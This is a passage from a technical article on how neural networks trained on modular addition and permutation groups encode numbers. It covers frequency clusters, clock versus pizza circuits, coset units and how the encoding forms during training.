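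| cos(A + B) | **½ cos(w(a + b − c))** + ½ cos(w(a + b + c) + 2φ₁ + 2φ₂) |
| cos(A − B) | ½ cos(w(a − b − c) − 2φ₂) + ½ cos(w(a − b + c) + 2φ₁) |

The term in bold is half the score that the algorithm needs, and it is the only one of the nine terms without a phase. Suppose many units have the same frequency, and their phases φ₁ and φ₂ are independent and spread evenly round the circle. Across these units, the positive and negative values of each of the other eight terms cancel to an average of 0, leaving only ½ cos(w(a + b − c)).

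A single unit can't raise the score of the correct answer the most for every sum, because its activation is one number that is never negative and multiplies the same output weights whatever the inputs are. If its largest output weight goes to 3, the unit raises the score of 3 the most for every sum. A group of units with the same frequency, called a frequency cluster, avoids this limit because its units have different phases.

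Seven units are enough to cancel the unwanted terms exactly if φ₁ increases by a seventh of a turn from one unit to the next and φ₂ is three times φ₁. The next table shows such a cluster at frequency 1 for the sum 5 + 4, with phases in sevenths of a turn and totals calculated from unrounded values.

| Unit | φ₁ | φ₂ | Activation | Answer it raises most | Added to the score of 2 | Added to the score of 3 |
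|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.26 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.64 | 3 | 1.64 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.01 | 6 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.55 | 2 | 1.55 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1.26 | 1 | 0.79 | −0.28 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.08 | 4 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 7.00 | | 3.50 | 2.18 |

Unit 2, the most active, raises the score of a wrong answer, 3, more than that of any other answer. The cluster as a whole still gives the correct answer, 2, a higher score than 3. The total for 3 is 0.62 times the total for 2, as in the frequency 1 column of the earlier table. Two more clusters with the same phases, at frequencies 2 and 3, complete the network. Its 21 hidden units together give the answer 2 a score of 10.5 and every other answer −1.75.

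### From the construction to trained networks

Gromov drew the phases at random, so the unwanted terms in his network cancel only approximately, though the cancellation improves as the number of units grows. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) therefore describes his network as implementing the algorithm in the limit of infinite width. A finite network can implement it exactly if its phases are well chosen, as the seven-unit cluster shows. Gromov points out that widening a network of this kind adds no new features, only more copies of each frequency with different phases.

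Gromov then trained networks with the same design and compared their weights with his formula. Their input weights were waves, and the phase of each unit's output weights was close to φ₁ + φ₂, as the derivation requires. The match was closer with AdamW, a popular training method, than with plain gradient descent. The trained networks also reached perfect accuracy with fewer units than the random construction needed. Gromov attributes this to training, which can adjust each phase to improve the cancellation.

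A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), also gives a reason to expect these weights. It applies to networks with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units, and describes the weights that maximise the margin for a given overall weight size. The margin is the smallest lead of a right answer over the closest wrong answer. In any such solution, each unit has a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution.

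The derivation needs a correction for the many networks that use the same input weights for a and b. With φ₁ = φ₂, the phases also drop out of the terms with 2a − c and 2b − c, so these terms remain after averaging, at half the strength of the term for the right answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that the complete set of frequencies then gives smaller false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these are at 3 and 1. The average scores, summed over the three frequencies, are 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for 3 and 1, and −0.5 for the rest.

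When weights are shared, using several frequencies has another benefit. The three surviving terms add up to ½ cos(w(a + b − c)) × (1 + cos(w(a − b))), so each cluster gives the right answer the highest score, but the strength of its contribution depends on the distance between a and b. For 5 + 4, the strengths at frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, so a network with only frequency 3 would barely separate the right answer from the others. For numbers two apart, such as 5 and 3, the strengths are 0.39, 0.05 and 0.81.

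Most networks trained on this task use ReLU instead of the square. Gromov found, but did not prove, that his weights also work with ReLU if the network has more units. Jianliang He and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice between the two functions matters in a trained network.

A network with 512 ReLU units was trained on the complete addition table for p = 23, and the ReLU was then replaced with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the square, the fourth power and the absolute value. It fell to about 4 per cent, the level expected from guessing, with the cube or with no function.

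A ReLU equals half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. When the phases in a cluster are evenly spread, the first term cancels out across units and the absolute value term remains. Like the square, the absolute value is the same for an input and its negative. The phases within each cluster of the trained network were spread almost evenly, so the derivation for squares is a good, though not exact, guide to ReLU networks.

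### The evidence from a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm by reverse-engineering a network that nobody had designed to use it. The network was a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113. Its input was three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, and it gave its answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of a and b, with 40,000 passes through this training set and a penalty on large weights. After training, it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly.

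The analysis began with a Fourier transform of the embedding, which shows how strongly each frequency is present in the learned values for the numbers 0 to 112. Random values would contain all 56 frequencies, but only six were notably strong in the embedding. The later parts of the network made significant use of five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Some of the multiplication happens before the hidden units, in the attention layer. This layer has four parts, called heads, which each pass a mixture of information about a and b to the equals sign. The proportions of the mixture are also waves in a and b, so mixing multiplies waves by waves. Two of the heads each produce these products at one frequency, and the other two mainly strengthen the waves from the embedding. The hidden layer then continues the multiplication. The transformer therefore divides the second step of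 the algorithm between two layers, while Gromov's network uses one.

For 433 of the 512 hidden units (84.6 per cent), a formula with a single key frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation. The formula contains sines and cosines of a and b at that frequency and products of two of them. The output weights fit the same grouping by frequency. For example, the output weights of the 44 units with frequency 14 contained almost only waves of that frequency. *On the geometry and topology of representations* gives a simpler formula for a unit's total input before the ReLU, one wave in a plus one wave in b, as in Gromov's construction.

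The hidden layer affects the scores almost entirely through ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured the activations along each direction for all pairs, and the predicted wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. A weighted sum of the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each key frequency k, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores.

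A good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on the fitted part, so they also changed the network and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.241 millionths |
| Replace the activations of the 433 units with their single-frequency formulas | 0.248 millionths |
| Keep only the parts of those formulas that are waves in a + b | 0.055 millionths |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the scores | 0.072 millionths |
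| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.119 millionths |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the transformer does worse than if it gave all 113 answers the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Artificial patterns created by the ablation may account for part of that damage, but the network with only the ten directions left works better than the intact network, apparently because the rest of the hidden layer adds a little noise.

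Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. The loss can rise without making the network's answers wrong. In the idealised version with five equal waves, the right answer still scores highest after frequency 52 is removed, but its lead falls from 2.41 to 0.76.

The account is incomplete, because the other 79 hidden units did not meet the criterion for a single frequency and 5 per cent of the variation in the scores remains unexplained. But the ablations make it unlikely that the network relies heavily on a second, quite different method.

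Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more transformers with the same design but different random starting weights. Each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. For example, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies again made the loss worse than guessing, and removing all the other frequencies again improved the loss. Transformers with two layers, or with p = 53 or 109, also used versions of the algorithm whenever they learned to generalise.

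The fit was poorest for networks trained with dropout. At a dropout rate of 20 per cent, the networks used eight or nine key frequencies, and the waves explained only 71 to 74 per cent of the variation in the scores. They were also slightly less accurate, at about 99.6 per cent. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough, and that dropout forces a network to build in redundancy.

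The algorithm also appears in networks other than transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports it in a recurrent network, where changing the weights confirmed that high accuracy depended on the frequencies. The number of frequencies varies with the network's design. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple networks with one hidden layer used all the available frequencies, and that one-layer transformers used far fewer.

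### Every number in every cluster

In these networks no hidden unit stands for a number. Even unit 4 in the seven-unit cluster, which seems the best candidate because it raises the answer 2 more than any other answer, does not stand for 2. Its activation averages 2.0 over the seven pairs that add up to 2 modulo 7, twice its average over the whole table, but it is only 0.20 for 2 + 0 and 6 + 3, and it is 3.25 for 0 + 1, where the answer is 1. No cut-off separates the pairs with the answer 2 from the others. The unit doesn't stand for an input either. Its weights from "a is 3" and "a is 5" are both 0.62, and its weight from "a is 4" is higher.

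The network represents each number as a pattern of activity across all the clusters. In the transformer, the 44 units of frequency 14 help represent all 113 numbers, and so do the units of the other four frequencies. This meets both of Hinton and colleagues' conditions for a distributed encoding, since each number involves many units and each unit helps represent many numbers. Frequencies are encoded differently, because most units serve only one. A researcher could find hundreds of units that are each tuned to one frequency, but no unit for the number 5.

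The effect of damaging a single unit is likewise spread out. Suppose we hold unit 2, the most active unit for 5 + 4, at 0. The frequency 1 cluster alone would then give the wrong answer, 1, which scores 2.77 against 1.86 for the right answer. With all three clusters, the right answer still scores highest, at 8.86, and the next-highest answers score 0.62.

The number of frequencies determines how far the code is from a local one. With p = 7 and all three frequencies, six values (a cosine and a sine per frequency) represent each answer. The dot product of the patterns for any two different answers is −0.5. Adding a seventh value of 0.71 to every pattern raises this to 0, so the seven patterns are orthogonal. A rotation then turns them into a one-hot code, apart from a change of scale, as it did with the concepts A to D. This code for the answers is therefore local by Blank's definition.

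The transformer represents 113 answers along ten directions. Ten dimensions have room for only ten orthogonal patterns, so no rotation can give each answer its own dimension, and the patterns for different answers must overlap. The network still gets the sums right because the overlap between two different answers is never more than about half of an answer's overlap with itself.

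## Rival hypotheses about the units of an addition network

Frequency clusters explain most of what Nanda and colleagues' transformer does, but researchers have described the units of such networks in other ways. Under the local hypothesis, each hidden unit stands for one number, one pair of inputs or one answer. Under the frequency hypothesis, units form clusters, and the units in each cluster share a frequency. Under the coset hypothesis, a unit detects a coset, an evenly spaced set of numbers such as 0, 4 and 8 in arithmetic modulo 12.

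| | Local units | Frequency clusters | Coset units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response as a increases | One narrow peak | A wave of one frequency | Equal responses to evenly spaced numbers |
| Effect of removing one unit | Errors on one number, pair or answer | Little harm | Harm to the answers in one coset |
| Effect of removing a group of units | Errors only on what those units stand for | Smaller leads for all answers | Confusion between numbers a fixed distance apart |

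### Which observations separate the hypotheses

In a network with one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, no hidden unit can respond to all the pairs with one answer and to nothing else, which rules out most local codes. The total that reaches a unit is one weight for a plus one weight for b, and perhaps a constant. Modulo 7, seven pairs have the answer 2, and together they use each weight for a once and each weight for b once. The same is true for every other answer, so the average total is the same for all answers. If a unit is on for all the pairs with the answer 2, this average is positive, so the unit must also be on for at least one pair with the answer 3.

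Units that each respond to a single number are possible, but a layer containing only such units could not add. The output score for 2 minus the score for 3 would be a term that depends on a plus a term that depends on b. Each value of a and each value of b occurs once among the pairs that add up to 2 and once among the pairs that add up to 3, so the difference would have the same average over both sets. For the network to add correctly, the difference must be positive for every pair in the first set and negative for every pair in the second.

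The remaining hypothesis is that each unit detects one pair of inputs. A unit with weight 1 from both "a is 5" and "b is 4" and a constant of −1 responds only to 5 + 4. But there are 9,409 pairs modulo 97, and Swaroop's network handled them with 256 hidden units. Pair units also wouldn't help the network add pairs outside the training set.

A transformer could have units for answers, because attention can multiply values for a and b before the hidden layer. We need measurements to find out whether it does, and several common ones don't help. The input that activates a unit most can make the unit seem local when it isn't. In the seven-unit cluster of the previous section, unit 2 is most active for 6 + 4, but it also responds strongly to 5 + 4.

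Counting peaks doesn't help either, because the count depends on how we order the numbers. A wave of frequency 14 has 14 peaks as a runs from 0 to 112, but only one broad peak if we list the numbers in the order they lie around that frequency's circle. Nothing about the network makes the usual order more natural than that one.

The width of the peak is more informative. The activation of a unit that responds to only one number out of 113 contains all 56 frequencies equally, so each explains 1.8 per cent of the variation. In most of the transformer's units, one frequency explained more than 85 per cent.

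If removing a single unit causes no errors, all three hypotheses remain possible, because a local unit may have duplicates. Removing a whole group is a better test, provided we look at which sums the network then gets wrong and what it answers instead.

### Cosets and approximate cosets

Modulo 12, steps of 4 divide the numbers into the four cosets {0, 4, 8}, {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 10} and {3, 7, 11}. The numbers in each coset leave the same remainder when divided by 4. Steps of 3 give the three cosets {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}, and the numbers in each leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

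We can use these cosets to add 7 and 10. Their remainders after division by 4 are 3 and 2. Those add up to 5, which leaves 1 when divided by 4, so the answer is in {1, 5, 9}. Their remainders after division by 3 are both 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is in {2, 5, 8, 11}. Only 5 is in both sets. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that exactly one number is in both, because 3 and 4 have no common factor and their product is 12.

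A hidden unit can detect a coset with a wave. At frequency 3, cos(2π × 3a/12) is 1 for 0, 4 and 8, and 0 or −1 for the other numbers. If a unit adds the values of this wave for a and b and subtracts 1, it is on only when both numbers are in {0, 4, 8}, so the answer is in {0, 4, 8} too. But the unit is off for 1 + 3, whose answer is also in that set. The averaging argument shows that no unit in this layer can respond to exactly the pairs whose answers are in {0, 4, 8}.

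The layer can instead have one unit for each pair of remainders the two inputs can leave, which takes 16 units for division by 4 and nine for division by 3. Each sum turns on one unit from each group, and these 25 units are enough to add modulo 12. Without the nine units for division by 3, the network could only narrow the answer to 7 + 10 down to 1, 5 or 9, so all its errors would be off by 4 or 8.

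A prime modulus has no such cosets, since no step size except 1 divides it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as the numbers reached from a starting point by taking a few equal steps in both directions. The step size is chosen so that each step brings the wave almost back to the same height. The table compares the wave of frequency 3 for the moduli 12 and 13.

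| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 12 | **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | −1 | 0 | |
| Modulo 13 | **1** | 0.12 | −0.97 | −0.35 | **0.89** | **0.57** | −0.75 | −0.75 | **0.57** | **0.89** | −0.35 | −0.97 | 0.12 |

Modulo 13, two steps of 4 from 0 lead to 4 and 8 in one direction and to 9 and 5 in the other. Together with 0, these numbers form the approximate coset {5, 9, 0, 4, 8}, whose weights fall from 1 at 0 to 0.57 at 5 and 8. A unit with this wave responds to all five numbers, most strongly to 0.

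The definition of an approximate coset sets no useful limit on the number of steps, so one can cover the whole circle. McCracken and colleagues prove that hidden units with wave-shaped weights respond on approximate cosets, but they point out that any wave satisfies the theorem. So for a prime modulus, the coset hypothesis makes no predictions about single units beyond those of the frequency hypothesis.

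A composite modulus allows a real test, because only some frequencies give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use those frequencies and apply the Chinese remainder theorem. With a modulus of 66, networks did learn them more often than other frequencies. But many networks learned only one such frequency alongside others that gave no exact cosets, and the units for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The method therefore does not seem to depend on exact cosets.

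### Clock and pizza circuits

Two networks can have the same frequencies and still combine the numbers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which learns how much information to take from each input. The other had constant attention, which could only add the embeddings of a and b. Both networks placed the numbers on circles.

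The name "clock" refers to the method that Nanda and colleagues found, in which the network multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get the point for a + b on the rim of the circle. "Pizza" refers to a method that works inside the circle:

1. The network takes the point halfway between a and b.
2. It finds which line through the centre this point lies on. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on the same line.
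3. It gives the highest score to the answer that belongs to that line.

On a circle with the numbers 0 to 11, each number is 30 degrees from the next. The midpoint of 1 and 2 lies at 45 degrees, as does the midpoint of 0 and 3. The midpoint of 7 and 8 lies at 225 degrees, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. Doubling either angle gives 90 degrees, the position of 3, which is the answer to all three sums. Such lines divide the circle into thin slices, hence the name.

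The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite numbers lie close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart.

This weakness appears in the scores as an extra factor. With w = 2πk/p, the clock method scores candidate c as cos(w(a + b − c)), and the pizza method multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For k = 1 and p = 59, the factor is almost 1 when a and b are neighbours and 0.03 when they are 29 apart. In the earlier network with squared activations and shared input weights, the scores also depended on a − b, through the square of this factor.

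Zhong and colleagues used the difference to tell the circuits apart.

| Test | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the effects of small changes to the two embeddings (1 means identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same a − b, relative to the overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

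In the pizza method, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so making the same small change to either one has the same effect on a score. In the clock method, the effects usually differ. The low value of 0.17 in the second row means that the distance between a and b largely determines the score of the right answer, as the pizza formula predicts.

When the constant-attention network was left with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, with no correct answers at certain distances between a and b. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the remaining scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Using several circles corrects most of the errors, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

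Other networks fell between the two types, and some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. These findings do not support the idea that each unit represents a single number, because the clock and pizza methods both spread each number over several circles.

### One geometry or two

In December 2025, Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed that these are different algorithms. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they trained hundreds of networks to add modulo 59 and studied all the units with the same frequency together, as a cluster. For each of the 3,481 input pairs, they plotted a cluster's pre-ReLU values as one point.

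Since most of these units receive one wave in a plus one wave in b, the shape that the points form depends on the phases. If each unit uses the same phase for both waves, its total is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The brackets contain the coordinates of the sum of the points for a and b, which is twice the pizza midpoint. All the totals in the cluster depend only on these two numbers, so the points form a flat disc. If the two phases are independent, the totals depend on four numbers, the coordinates of the points for a and b, and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring.

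The clock method would instead produce a circle, with one point for each answer. Units of this kind can't produce that circle, because if a unit's total depended only on the answer, then by the averaging argument that total would be the same for every answer.

Two dimensions explained over 99 per cent of the variation in a cluster, both in the constant-attention network that Zhong and colleagues had described as a pizza and in the network they had described as a clock. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention, formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock doesn't arise naturally, and that all these networks use a torus or a flattened version of it.

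Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' appendices show that some differences remain. In networks with learned attention, a few units also receive a wave in a + b, which requires multiplication, so attention performs part of the clock computation. The two transformer designs also differed clearly in the similarity test from the first row of the table above. The distance between their results was 0.78, compared with 1.35 for the most different pair of designs. The researchers label this a very strong difference in their table, but describe the designs as very close in their text. However, the test didn't reliably identify the design of an individual network, and results for networks with learned attention varied widely. The evidence better supports a difference in how much multiplication takes place before the hidden units than two separate kinds of circuit.

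Whether two circuits count as the same algorithm also depends on how much detail the description includes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, count two descriptions as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They tested a measure based on this idea on transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 once, using four methods based on sorting and two based on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. A measure like this can show that two sorting methods differ in detail but are related, which may also be the best description of clocks and pizzas.

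### Matrices or cosets in permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose members combine in pairs according to a few rules. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, S5, and the 720 ways of rearranging six form S6. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order usually matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method that would work for any finite group. It uses a representation, which in mathematics is a set of matrices, one per member of the group, that multiply in the same way as the members combine. The network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate c. The candidate's score is the trace of this product, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The trace is highest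 for the right answer, where the product is the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations in a plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues analysed a network with 128 hidden units that had learned S5. Seven units served a representation that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another 119 served the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices, and two were always off. Removing the part of the activity that corresponded to the answer's standard matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They could also recover the matrices from the hidden layer by changing the axes.

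*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the same design and reached a different conclusion. It reported units tuned to cosets, which are sets of rearrangements such as the 24 members of S5 that put object 5 in position 1. In one example, a unit has five possible input values for a (4, 2, 0, −2 and −4) and five for b. The two values add up to zero if the combined rearrangement is in the coset. Otherwise the total is positive or negative, and the ReLU passes on only positive totals.

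The unit therefore detects answers outside the coset, but it misses half of them. A second unit with the signs reversed detects the other half. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of an object and a position apply is enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

The two accounts predict nearly the same scores. With the standard matrices, the trace for a candidate is the number of positions where it matches the right answer, minus 1. In the coset account, the score depends on how many cosets contain both the candidate and the right answer, which for cosets of this kind is also the number of positions where they match.

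Examining the whole hidden layer doesn't show which hypothesis is right either. The 25 cosets and the 16 entries of the standard matrix span the same subspace, apart from a constant. A change of axes can therefore recover the matrices from a layer whose units detect cosets, much as a rotation turned the distributed code for the concepts A to D into a local one.

The single units provide better evidence. For each unit in 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, Stander and colleagues compared how much its input values varied within cosets with how much they varied overall, trying every family of cosets. For over 99.2 per cent of units, the input values varied less within the cosets of some family than overall, and for most units they hardly varied there at all. When they removed the units that failed this test, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99 and 98 per cent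 in the other two.

They also changed the S5 networks in ways that the coset account says should matter or not matter.

| Change | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 2 millionths |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 22.4 |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 2 millionths |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | Less than a trillionth |

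The absolute value detects both positive and negative totals, so one unit can replace two. Stander and colleagues argue that the matrix account doesn't predict the improvement. But an addition network based on frequencies also kept perfect accuracy after this replacement, so tolerating the replacement is not in itself a sign of cosets. A more specific finding is that the output weights of units tuned to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. For units tuned to different but related cosets, the average correlation was close to zero, even though these units often belonged to the same representation.

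Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, judge that both accounts describe the weights of individual units correctly but don't explain precisely how the units combine. They turned their own explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every pair of inputs. On 100 networks for the group S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. Some of these networks didn't fit their explanation.

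### What "universal" means

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which networks learn the same features and circuits, from a weak one, in which they only follow the same principles. They trained networks on seven groups. Every network fitted the matrix method, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different representations, and different numbers of them. They concluded that only the weak version is true. But if the units detect cosets, the matrix method is not the principle the networks share.

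McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract principle called the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. Under this principle, the network learns a handful of frequencies, each with units that respond on different approximate cosets, and the right answer is the one consistent with all the frequencies. McCracken and colleagues call this outline universal, though networks may use different frequencies and weights, and the clock and pizza algorithms both count as versions of it. They compare the outline to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures.

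Their theory also predicts how many frequencies are enough. If a network picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, a probability of 90 per cent and δ = 0.25, nine frequencies are enough. Making the modulus ten times larger adds only about three. McCracken and colleagues found this slow, logarithmic growth in networks with a learned embedding and in networks with several hidden layers, for both prime and composite moduli. Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer still learned every frequency, and the researchers don't know why an embedding or another layer changes this.

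McCracken and colleagues also replaced hidden units with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent across a wide range of training settings. This is good evidence that waves are common to addition networks. The evidence for a principle that also covers permutations is weaker. For permutations, they relied on Stander and colleagues' results instead of training their own networks, and they leave the claim about all groups as a conjecture. The principle is also hard to refute because the definition of an approximate coset is broad.

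### Frequency or number as the encoded concept

A unit with one frequency seems to be a local code for that frequency and part of a distributed code for numbers. Both descriptions are possible because, as Hinton pointed out, a code is local or distributed only relative to a set of concepts.

However, a frequency is an odd choice of concept. The concept "Paris" is present in some texts and absent from others, and a Paris unit's activation indicates whether it is present. Frequency 14 is present in every input, because every number has a position on every circle. The activation of a frequency-14 unit depends instead on where a and b lie on circle 14.

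A more accurate description is therefore that the network has several variables, one for each circle, and a separate group of units for each variable. Within each group, the code is distributed, because every unit helps represent many positions. Calling the network local because each unit has one frequency describes how the network divides its units among variables, not how it encodes each variable's value.

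Exact cosets are more like ordinary concepts, since an item either belongs to one or doesn't. "Leaves remainder 1 after division by 4" is true of 5 and false of 6, and "object 5 is in position 1" is true of some rearrangements and false of others. In the 25-unit network for addition modulo 12, each unit stands for one combination of remainders, such as 3 for a and 2 for b. The units form a local code for combinations of remainders and a distributed code for the numbers 0 to 11, just as the "even" unit in the earlier example was a local code for evenness and part of a distributed code for 2.

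The task requires the network to tell answers apart, not to output frequencies or remainders, which is a reason to classify its code as local or distributed by how it represents numbers. By that standard, the clock, pizza, matrix and coset accounts all describe distributed codes.

### A number carried by timing

These accounts all assume that a network represents a number by a fixed pattern of activity. *Phase Codes Emerge in Recurrent Neural Networks Optimized for Modular Arithmetic* describes networks in which the pattern keeps changing. Each network had 100 recurrent units and received three numbers (0, 1 or 2) as brief pulses at random moments within one second. At the end of that second, it had to indicate whether their sum was a multiple of 3.

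In some of the trained networks, the activity went round a closed loop even without input. Each pulse shifted it forwards or backwards by an amount that depended on the number and hardly at all on when the pulse arrived. The shifts added up, so the phase difference between the network's activity and what it would have been without pulses represented the running total modulo 3. By the end of the trial, the activity had settled into one of three clusters, one for each remainder.

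Hinton and colleagues' definition of a distributed encoding applies at that final moment, when each remainder has its own pattern over many units. It applies less neatly earlier in the trial, because the activity repeats the same patterns and one pattern can stand for different totals at different times. To read the total, we need to know the time as well as the activation of every unit. A search for units or directions could miss the code if it ignored timing.

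Only some of the 90 networks worked this way. In one of the others, the activity settled at one of six points arranged in a hexagon, and each pulse moved it clockwise around them. In another, the resting points lay along a line, and each pulse moved the activity along it. A line is enough for this task because three such numbers never add up to more than 6, so the total doesn't need to wrap round.

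## How the encoding forms during training

A network that answers every training pair correctly but fails on nearly all the others has stored the training pairs in some form. This doesn't require a local code, with one hidden unit per pair. Measurements made during training show that many networks move from stored examples to a shared algorithm, but not that the frequency clusters found in finished networks replace a local code.

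### Storing pairs without a unit for each

Nanda and colleagues' transformer had 512 hidden units and about 3,831 training pairs, too few units for each pair to have its own. Even a network with enough units can memorise the pairs without dedicating a unit to each. Suppose three pairs produce the patterns [1, 1, 0], [0, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 1] in three hidden units. Each unit is on for two of the pairs, yet an output unit with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 gives 1 for the first pair and 0 for the other two. Moving the minus sign to another weight picks out another pair. The network can therefore memorise three unrelated answers with a distributed code, much as Hinton and colleagues' network stored 20 strings in 20 shared units.

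If a layer's input weights are random, each unit is on for about half of the training pairs. If the layer also has at least as many units as there are training pairs, some set of output weights will usually produce any given answers for those pairs. A perfect score on the training pairs therefore doesn't show whether the encoding is local or distributed.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

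Nanda and colleagues tracked their transformer through training with two progress measures based on the algorithm it had learned by the end. To compute both measures, they wrote the scores for all pairs (a, b) as a sum of waves in a and b.

- For the restricted loss, they keep only the constant part and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. The loss of what remains shows how well the network would add if it used nothing but the final algorithm.
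- For the excluded loss, they remove the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so losing five should do them little harm. The excluded loss therefore shows how well the network could answer the training pairs without the algorithm.

They divided training into three phases, measured here in passes through the training set.

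| | Memorisation (0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

In the middle phase, the network changes how it computes its answers to the training pairs, though the answers themselves hardly change. The rising excluded loss shows that it relies increasingly on the key frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. The algorithm has mostly formed by the time test accuracy jumps.

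Accuracy lags because the remains of the memorised solution add arbitrary amounts to the scores of answers to unseen pairs. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, for example, the three-frequency algorithm gives the right answer, 2, a score of 3 and every other answer −0.5. If the memorised part adds 6 to the score of the answer 0, that answer wins with 5.5. When the memorised part has shrunk by half, the answer 0 scores only 2.5 and the network answers correctly. The network's answer therefore changes suddenly even though the memorised part shrinks steadily. In the real transformer, accuracy was better during training when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in the scores, which fits this explanation. But this threshold effect doesn't fully explain the jump in accuracy, because the weights also shrink faster during cleanup than before it.

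Researchers can use these measures to explain the jump after it happens, but not to predict when it will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. Researchers then don't need to know the key frequencies in advance, but they still need to know that the network will use waves.

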